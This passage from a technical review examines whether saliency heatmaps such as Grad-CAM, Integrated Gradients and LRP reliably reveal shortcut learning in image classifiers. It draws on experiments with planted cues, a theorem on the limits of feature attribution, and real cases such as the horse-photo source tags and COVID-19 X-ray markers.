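The denominator is the model's reliance on the cue. Suppose again that an X-ray scores 7 with the hospital tag and 3 without it. If a swap in an early layer lowers the score to 4, withdrawability is 3/4. If the same swap in a later layer lowers it only to 6.6, withdrawability is 0.4/4, or 0.1, so most of the tag's influence now reaches the score through other positions. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" from the first layer that begins a run of three layers with withdrawability of 0.2 or less.

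Wang and Lu used two datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures. UrbanCars shows city cars and country cars with a background and a second object, each of which matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time. They paired pictures with copies that had either a background of the opposite kind or the same background without the second object. They kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the model's score by at least 0.5, so the results describe cues that the model relied on.

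| Dataset | Network | Locality fell first | Cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last. "Locality fell first" means that locality dropped to half its starting value before lock-in, and it covers only the pairs where both happened. So in most pictures, the cue's information spreads out while its original position still controls the effect, and that position loses control some layers later.

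In Waterbirds the cue is the whole background, so the swap replaces nearly everything except the bird. If the score hardly moves, the background's influence must be coming through the bird's positions. In a vision transformer, it can also come through the extra position that gathers information for the class scores, which Wang and Lu never overwrite. In the last layer of a standard vision transformer, the score depends only on that position, so withdrawability there must be zero whatever the model has learned. ResNet-50 has no such position, so its late lock-in is better evidence of mixing between parts of the picture.

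Wang and Lu also checked whether any swap would produce this pattern. Replacing one background with another of the same kind did not, nor did swapping random regions of the same size. Swapping neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect. Enlarging the swapped region delayed lock-in without removing it, so the depths in the table depend partly on how large an area is outlined as the cue. When they chose the replacement backgrounds differently, the lock-in depth changed by no more than a tenth of the network for 60.3 per cent of 2,312 pairs.

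### What this implies for late-layer heatmaps

Wang and Lu's results are about swaps, so their bearing on heatmaps is an inference. For ResNet-50 it can be worked out exactly, because that network ends with the layers that CAM requires. Let $M^c_u$ be the value of the CAM map at position $u$. For a swap in the last feature maps, the formula for withdrawability becomes

$$W_{\text{last}} = \frac{\sum_{u \in Q}\big(M^c_u(x) - M^c_u(x^{\setminus q})\big)}{\sum_{u}\big(M^c_u(x) - M^c_u(x^{\setminus q})\big)}.$$

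Withdrawability at the last layer is the share of the cue's net effect on the CAM map that lies at the cue's own position. If it is still 0.2 or less there, at most a fifth of the water's net effect lies over the water. The rest lies over the bird, where a reader would take it as a sign that the network recognised the bird. The CAM map is computed correctly, but it describes cells of the last layer, and readers take it as a description of the pixels underneath.

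Grad-CAM++ combines the same feature maps with different weights, so the equation no longer holds exactly, but its maps should have the same problem. The size of the error will vary between pictures, since 6.8 per cent of the pairs showed high withdrawability throughout. Drawing the map from an earlier layer would reduce the mixing, but would produce the noisier and less class-specific maps that Domeniconi and colleagues describe.

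Timing also matters for repairs. Wang and Lu trained an add-on that picks a layer for each picture and rebuilds the values at the cue's positions in that layer as if the cue were absent. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8 to 93.8 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.7 to 77.3 per cent on UrbanCars. Using the same layer for every picture gave 91.4 and 73.9 per cent. The user has to supply an outline of the cue, so the method can only repair a shortcut that someone has already found.

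### The randomisation tests of 2018

Defenders of Grad-CAM can point to the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper that also had Adebayo as first author. It proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, or training the network on shuffled labels, and then redrawing the heatmaps. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. Some popular methods failed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passed.

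Passing these tests shows only that the maps depend on the weights. In the fur example, random weights would change the Grad-CAM map, but the heat at the bottom position would still be false. P and Q have identical maps despite having different weights. The tests rule out methods that ignore the network, but they don't show whether a map that responds to the weights has its heat in the right place.

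### Two cues, one score each

A heatmap can correctly highlight both the hospital tag and the immature bones without showing how the model combines them, because it gives each region a single score. One model might predict "pre-puberty" only when both cues are present, so erasing either one changes the prediction. Another might predict it when at least one is present, so erasing only one changes nothing. The two cues matter equally within each model, so a method that treats inputs alike will highlight them equally. After rescaling, the heatmaps for the two models can be identical.

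Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested this kind of problem on small artificial datasets whose labels followed logical rules built from AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is positive). Each dataset also contained inputs that did not affect the label, so a good saliency method should score every necessary input above all of those. They compared 14 methods on 21 datasets, using small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on networks that classified every test case correctly.

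No method met the standard consistently. Grad-CAM++ scored at least one necessary input below an irrelevant one in 50.4 per cent of cases, averaged over the two classes, and Grad-CAM did so in 46.5 per cent. Integrated Gradients did best on this measure, at 26.4 per cent. It adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input, such as a black picture, to the real input. In the overall ranking by type of measure, Grad-CAM came 12th and Grad-CAM++ 13th.

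Most of the methods performed worse when several inputs were needed together. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ performed worse when any one of several inputs was enough. That is a serious problem for finding shortcuts, because in most training pictures the shortcut and the proper cue point to the same answer.

These datasets are very different from photographs. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect XOR to be rare in images, where AND and OR should cover most cases. They also note that an irrelevant input can shift a network's numerical output slightly without changing its answer, so some heat on such inputs may be correct. The maps did contain useful information. When they averaged Grad-CAM scores over many examples and used pairs of them as weights in a simple classifier, the classifier reproduced the network's answers 74.6 per cent of the time, the second-best result of the 14.

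### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for a whole family of methods. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. Two properties define it. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ for the input features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

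$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the distribution of baselines. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone.

Even with a single feature, completeness can require the same score for two models that respond differently to a change in that feature. In this example, the feature is the strength of a watermark on an X-ray, from 0 (absent, the baseline) to 1 (fully visible). Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 with the watermark's strength. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1 by half strength and then stays there. A complete method has to give a fully visible watermark a score of 1 in both models. But if the watermark fades from 1 to 0.8, A's output falls to 0.8 and B's does not change.

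The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the picture with many different behaviours further away. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

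The user must decide, from the scores alone, whether the model responds to a feature near the given input. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user is right when the model does respond and how often the user is right when it does not, taking the least favourable model in each case. A user who ignores the scores and answers "responds" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second, for a total of 1. No rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

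This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be far from the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a theoretical analysis of average errors over a set of polynomial models, and report experiments on eight standard datasets in which the methods also failed. The theorem does not cover the case where the cue changes all the way to its baseline value. In the watermark example, the score of 1 equals the effect of removing the watermark completely, which is the model's reliance on it. When several features interact, the score and this effect can differ.

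*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the difficulty starts with much simpler models, and presents a proof that linear attribution fails for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features. Such methods fit the problem of the tag and the bones, where the missing information is about the pair.

Grad-CAM++ does not meet the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because it is neither complete nor linear. Completeness requires the map to add up to a quantity that depends on a baseline, and Grad-CAM++ has no baseline. In the example of P and Q, the unscaled map added up to about 3.62, while the class score was 1. The method is not linear because the exponential makes the heat from one feature depend on what all the others add to the score. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against Grad-CAM++.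 The evidence against its maps comes from the blocked network, the mixing of positions and direct examples such as P and Q.

To check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more laborious method, in which the user changes the feature, runs the model again, and repeats this many times.

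## Can a heatmap reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature and running the model again, but this works only for someone who knows which feature to change. Engineers often use heatmaps to find that feature, hoping to see an unexpected bright patch over a cue they had not thought of. Several research groups have tested whether this works by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and then examining the heatmaps. Because they planted the shortcut themselves, they know what the heatmaps should show.

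### Tag, stripe and blur

The tagged hand X-rays come from the best-known experiment of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues published in 2022. They tested four heatmap methods: the simple gradient method, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop. All four date from 2017 or earlier, and none belongs to the Grad-CAM family. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Guided Backprop also uses gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

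Besides the tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They repeated the experiment on knee X-rays graded for arthritis and on photographs of ten dog breeds, each time attaching the cue to one class.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the cue's class $j$. The share that switched to that class is the spurious score:

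$$S = P\big(\hat y(x^{+q}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the model's answer for picture $x$, and $x^{+q}$ is the same picture with the cue added. If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and models that scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class counted as normal. A model that scores 0.5 belongs to neither group, so the results apply only to very strong shortcuts.

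The comparisons between heatmaps use structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, on which identical pictures score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They define three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
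- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps of a picture without the cue. It represents an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and happens to inspect pictures that lack it. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's maps then look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a picture with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to use the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

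The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
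| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the tag was in the picture, all four methods marked it reasonably well. None of them did so for the blur. (An appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur models under the label "SISM-GT". If that label means similarity to the ideal map, the two tables disagree.)

The false alarms are a more serious problem. The normal models ignored the tag, yet their maps resembled the ideal map of a model that uses only the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal models' gradient maps matched this tag-only map better than the spurious models' maps did, with SSIM scores of 0.76 and 0.71. SSIM may exaggerate the resemblance, because a map that marks only a small tag is dark almost everywhere and so resembles any other map that is mostly dark. The same effect would inflate the known-signal scores.

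### Different maps, but no warning

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a tag or stripe that the user doesn't know about. Their cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the wording suggests. For the tag, the gradient method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, or just above it. So the two kinds of model produced quite different maps on pictures without a tag. Only Guided Backprop gave similar maps (0.64 to 0.75), and the paper cites earlier findings that methods of this type hardly respond to the weights of a network's later layers.

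But a difference between two maps doesn't by itself reveal a shortcut. Two normal models with different random starting weights may also produce different maps. The tables don't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut. An engineer also usually has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with. She would see a pattern of heat on a hand, with nothing in it to suggest a hospital tag. The conclusion may well be right, but the similarity scores are weak evidence for it.

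### The blinded user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A random half were blinded, so they heard nothing about possible spurious signals, while the others received an explicit warning.

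Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. A third group saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, warned |
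|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No blinded group rejected the spurious model. Among the warned groups, only the one using TCAV rejected it, giving a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the methods helps people find a shortcut they haven't heard of.

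The SmoothGrad results are a little more favourable. Blinded participants with heatmaps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. The heatmaps seem to have lowered their confidence in the spurious model specifically, since they still gave the normal model a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that feels neutral about a model might still use it. Medians on a five-point scale also obscure much of the variation in ratings, and these participants were judging dog breeds, so the study is weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a map of an X-ray.

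### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) answered Adebayo and colleagues later the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They claim in the subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. They distinguish whether a heatmap contains information about the shortcut from whether a person can see it. To study the first question, they replace the person with a trained classifier.

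For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, and then had to tell from single heatmaps whether each of the remaining 60 models relied on the shortcut. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If $P_s$ and $P_n$ are the distributions of heatmaps from the two kinds of model, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

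$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_s, P_n).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. Real classifiers often do not reach this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

Cardozo and colleagues used pictures from dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which shows computer-generated solid objects. They planted three kinds of cue: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on dSprites, depending on the cue, and 99 to 100 per cent on 3dshapes. In the hardest case, the picture lacked the cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never accompanied. Accuracy then was 59 to 69 per cent on dSprites but still 98 to 100 per cent on 3dshapes,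 although the researchers saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

This fits the low cause-for-concern scores, since training on a shortcut can change the maps even where the cue is missing. But it does not show that anyone can find an unsuspected shortcut this way. The classifier was trained on 140 models that researchers had already sorted by whether they used this particular cue, and an engineer who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. The reported tests also covered only that cue. The classifier may have picked up some general side effect of the altered training data, such as noisier gradients, which would not help to identify the cue.

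Cardozo and colleagues also show that SSIM scores may mean little. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which marked a stripe wherever the spurious model used it, and random heatmaps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own score separated the two clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues, however, report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The contradiction probably comes from different settings, since SSIM contains constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. The labels "weak" and "high" therefore can't be compared across papers.

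### A white square in the corner

A small test by Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, does include Grad-CAM. The book is a set of lecture notes written, according to its preface, by an AI model, so the test counts as a classroom demonstration, not a research result. The training set was 300 cat pictures and 300 car pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One network learned from the original pictures, and a second learned from the same pictures with a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the top left corner of every car picture.

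The second network learned the shortcut. It labelled 98.0 per cent of the test pictures correctly when the marker appeared with the cars, but only 63.0 per cent without the marker. The first network scored 83.5 per cent with the marker and 86.5 per cent without it. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the 5-by-5-pixel marker.

| Network | Test pictures | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
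|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM clearly succeeded on the marked pictures. The first network was the control, and its maps never peaked on the marker, so the marker's white color alone does not explain the peak.

The 92 per cent on clean pictures is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes it as a sign that Grad-CAM can expose a shortcut even where the cue is absent. The table has no figure for the first network on clean pictures, so there is no direct control, although the 0 per cent on marked pictures makes a high figure unlikely. A bright, empty corner might be correct, since the absence of a marker is evidence for "cat". Some of the heat might also be false, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that a network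 does not use at all. Either way, an engineer who saw a bright, empty corner would have to guess what belonged there. Birchfield's count also depended on knowing the marker's exact position, and he adds that such tools help only "if you know to check".

None of the experiments so far included Grad-CAM++. Judging by its formula, it would probably mark the white square too, since it combines the same feature maps as Grad-CAM.

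### Heat on anything that stands out

A model's heatmap may highlight a watermark because the watermark predicts the class, or only because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

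The networks' AUC on each kind of test data shows what they learned. Each figure is an average over 25 combinations of data split and starting weights.

| Training data | Tested with shortcut | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

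The first network did best while the shortcut held and got much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the class. A useful heatmap method should therefore put more heat on the watermark for this network than for the second. Clark and colleagues measured this by dividing the average heat in the watermark's area $W$ by the average over all $D$ pixels, where $a_p$ is the heat at pixel $p$:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W}|a_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p}|a_p|}.$$

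They tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, an older method called Deconvolution, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. With all five methods, the ratio was around 2 for pictures with a watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while the difference in training between the first two networks explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

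Heatmaps for the networks trained without watermarks put even more heat on the watermark than heatmaps for the other networks did. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat mostly follows what stands out in the picture rather than what the network has learned.

The formulas are part of the reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a bright pixel at 0.9 gets three times the heat of a darker one at 0.3 if their average gradients are equal. Clark and colleagues tested the role of brightness by reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But gradient-based SHAP and one LRP variant now gave watermarks less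 heat than the same area without them. So did Integrated Gradients for the two networks that had seen watermarks in training.

Some of the heat on the watermark may still be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks had an average AUC of 0.898 on clean pictures and 0.847 when most dog pictures had a watermark, which suggests that the unfamiliar watermark was disturbing their scores. A network with balanced training may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. In both cases the output may depend on the watermark, but the network hasn't learned a shortcut, and repairing it as if it had could make it worse. A bright watermark on the heatmap could reflect a shortcut or either of these cases, and the map alone doesn't show which.

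Birchfield's control network, whose maps never peaked on the marker, need not contradict this, because the two tests measure different things. An area can have twice the average heat without containing the brightest pixel. Birchfield's methods also do not multiply gradients by the brightness of the input pixels. Clark and colleagues tested no method from the Grad-CAM family and only one type of network, with default settings throughout, so it is unclear how far their result applies to Grad-CAM++. Their test would be easy to repeat with Grad-CAM++, since it needs only one network trained with the watermark as a shortcut and one trained with balanced watermarks.

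### Looking at the training images instead

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can make errors when the shortcut is absent. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Their Grad-CAM map of one such error highlights the sheep.

This follows from the formula. A channel that detects red squares outputs roughly zero when there is no red square, so it adds almost nothing to the map, however large its weight. Grad-CAM++ changes only the weight, so it has the same limitation. The rule isn't strict, though, because some channel in Birchfield's network must have been active in the empty corner of his clean pictures.

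Bacha and George therefore search the training data. Their method, training feature attribution, first finds the training images that most affected a given prediction, and then draws a heatmap on those images. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, each with its correct label, it computes

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the network's error, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on $z$ also reduces the error on $z'$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image then shows which parts of that image affect the link. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were other sheep, and the heat on them lay mainly on the red square.

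The first step alone would not have been enough, because the red square was on the sheep pictures by design and any influential sheep picture would have contained it. The second step revealed the shortcut by marking the square and not the animal. This is only one illustrated case, but Bacha and George also report that the heat on the square grew as they put it on more of the training pictures and the network came to rely on it more.

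The researchers tested the general method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept only the hottest pixels of each training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the altered image for one step. Keeping the hottest 20 per cent of pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20 per cent increased it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically reliable for every share from 10 to 60 per cent. This suggests that the maps find pixels that matter for learning, but the experiment did not test whether an engineer would recognise a shortcut in them. The method also requires the training data, which users of someone else's model rarely have.

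### What has to go right

An ordinary heatmap can reveal a shortcut only if a person can see the cue as a separate thing. The tag and the white square qualify, but the blurred background does not. A property of the whole picture is even harder to detect. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in their training data and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The network's AUC was 0.968 on data where this pattern held and 0.643 on data where it did not. Because such a cue has no region of its own, they scored lightness separately from hue and saturation. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of what the network had learned.

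The engineer also has to inspect a picture that contains the cue. If a tag appears in 2 per cent of the pictures and she looks at 20 random heatmaps, the chance that none includes the tag is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent. Adebayo and colleagues add that the heatmap must be for the class that the cue indicates, so a map for "late puberty" may not show a tag that indicates "pre-puberty".

Combining many heatmaps makes the result depend less on luck. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ranks parts of the picture by their average heat over a whole test set. It tested this on networks that learned to tell zebras from horses with a watermark on varying shares of the training pictures. When about 25 per cent of the training pictures had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between pictures with and without it, but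 the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 parts. With more watermarks in training, the accuracy gap grew to 50 points while the rank improved only to 1.5, so the shortcut showed up in the heatmaps before it had much effect on accuracy. But the watermark was one of the 12 parts in the ranking, and every picture in the test set contained it. Watermarks also attract heat in networks that have not learned the shortcut, so a high rank has to be compared with the rank in such a network.

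A classifier that displays what it has learned about a class as a whole also avoids the need to choose pictures. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents such a model for chest X-rays. When the training X-rays of enlarged hearts had the text "CXR-ROOM1" on them, the model's picture of that class included the text, which was readable. The method works only for models built this way, so it can't be used to check an existing classifier.

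Finally, someone has to recognise the bright region as a problem. Software can help by cutting pictures into segments and testing each one, but when Adebayo and colleagues tried this, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A person who suspects the tag will recognise it on a heatmap much more easily, but can also erase the tag and measure the model's reliance on it directly, without risking a false alarm from the map. For that person, the heatmap saves work mainly when the cue is hard to edit out of a picture, as with an anatomical feature.

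## How were shortcuts in real classifiers exposed?

For a classifier without a planted shortcut, nobody knows in advance what a correct heatmap should look like. If the heatmap looks suspicious, researchers still need another method to check whether the model relies on the highlighted cue. The best-known cases date from 2019 and 2020, and one of them was exposed without heatmaps.

### The tag on the horse pictures

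*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes a picture through statistics of its small patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 classes of object, and both were very accurate on held-out pictures of horses.

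The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the class score. If $R_j$ is the share of the score that value $j$ in one layer has received, value $i$ in the layer before it receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that $i$ contributed to $j$. If $j$ holds a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Every step keeps the total the same, so the scores of the pixels add up to the class score. A similar rule exists for Fisher vector classifiers.

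The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while most of the heat in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap fell on a line of text in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags because people rarely check 9,963 photographs one by one.

Two edits then showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

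Without the heatmap, nobody would have thought to cut out the tag. The conditions were also favourable, because the tag is small, separate from the horse and easy to recognise, and the researchers could compare the heatmap with the second model's.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a rare pattern is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups:

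1. The software computes an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. It shrinks the maps to one small, uniform size, which makes them quicker to compare and reduces the influence of fine detail.
3. It groups them by spectral clustering. This method links each map to the maps most similar to it, writes the links as a matrix, and computes the matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that depend on how the links are arranged.
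4. It looks for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues, called an eigengap. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the values might be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and then 0.4. The jump after the fourth value suggests four groups.

A person then looks at a few maps from each group and decides whether the pattern makes sense.

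SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the heat lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it lay on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably produced two groups because shrinking both formats to the same size puts it in a different place in each. SpRAy groups maps by where the heat lies, so a person has to notice that two groups have the same cause.

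SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had passed the test with the horse pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found several clearly separate groups of aeroplane heatmaps, and the heatmaps in one group highlighted the padding. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed substantially.

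The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding. The individual maps showed it, but heat at the edge of a blue sky may not look odd until many pictures show it in the same place. This supports clustering as a way to find unsuspected shortcuts, although it is only one example, and the researchers still needed an edit to confirm the shortcut.

SpRAy can't distinguish between cues that produce the same heatmaps. It would find identical groups for models P and Q, which used a beak and a colour tint at the same spot. A cue that appears in a different place in every picture may not form a group at all.

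### COVID-19 and the markings on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical one. They eventually audited hundreds of variants to account for randomness in training, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

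The usual training data made shortcuts almost unavoidable. All 408 positive X-rays came from a repository of images collected from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where they lost about half of their predictive performance. A second set of networks, trained on the Spanish data, also did much worse on the first dataset than on held-out Spanish images. The second drop was surprising because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and research team.

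A classifier's performance can drop on new data for reasons other than shortcuts. For example, patients whose X-rays appear in articles may have more visible disease than patients who merely tested positive. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. Simpler models did no better. These results made shortcuts the most likely explanation but didn't show what the shortcuts were.

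The researchers then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease is. They also highlighted the "L" and "R" markers that show which side of the patient is which, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues overstated the mathematical guarantee that Expected Gradients marks important pixels and leaves unimportant ones dark, which was part of their reason for trusting the method. Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers it. DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the guarantee, though, because they also edited the images.

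They began with counterfactual images, which are altered copies of a picture that show what would have to be different for it to get another label. To make them, they trained a pair of image generators. Generator $G$ turns a negative X-ray into one that looks positive, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which forces the generators to make convincing changes. A third part of the training penalises changes that the other generator can't undo:

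$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1 .$$

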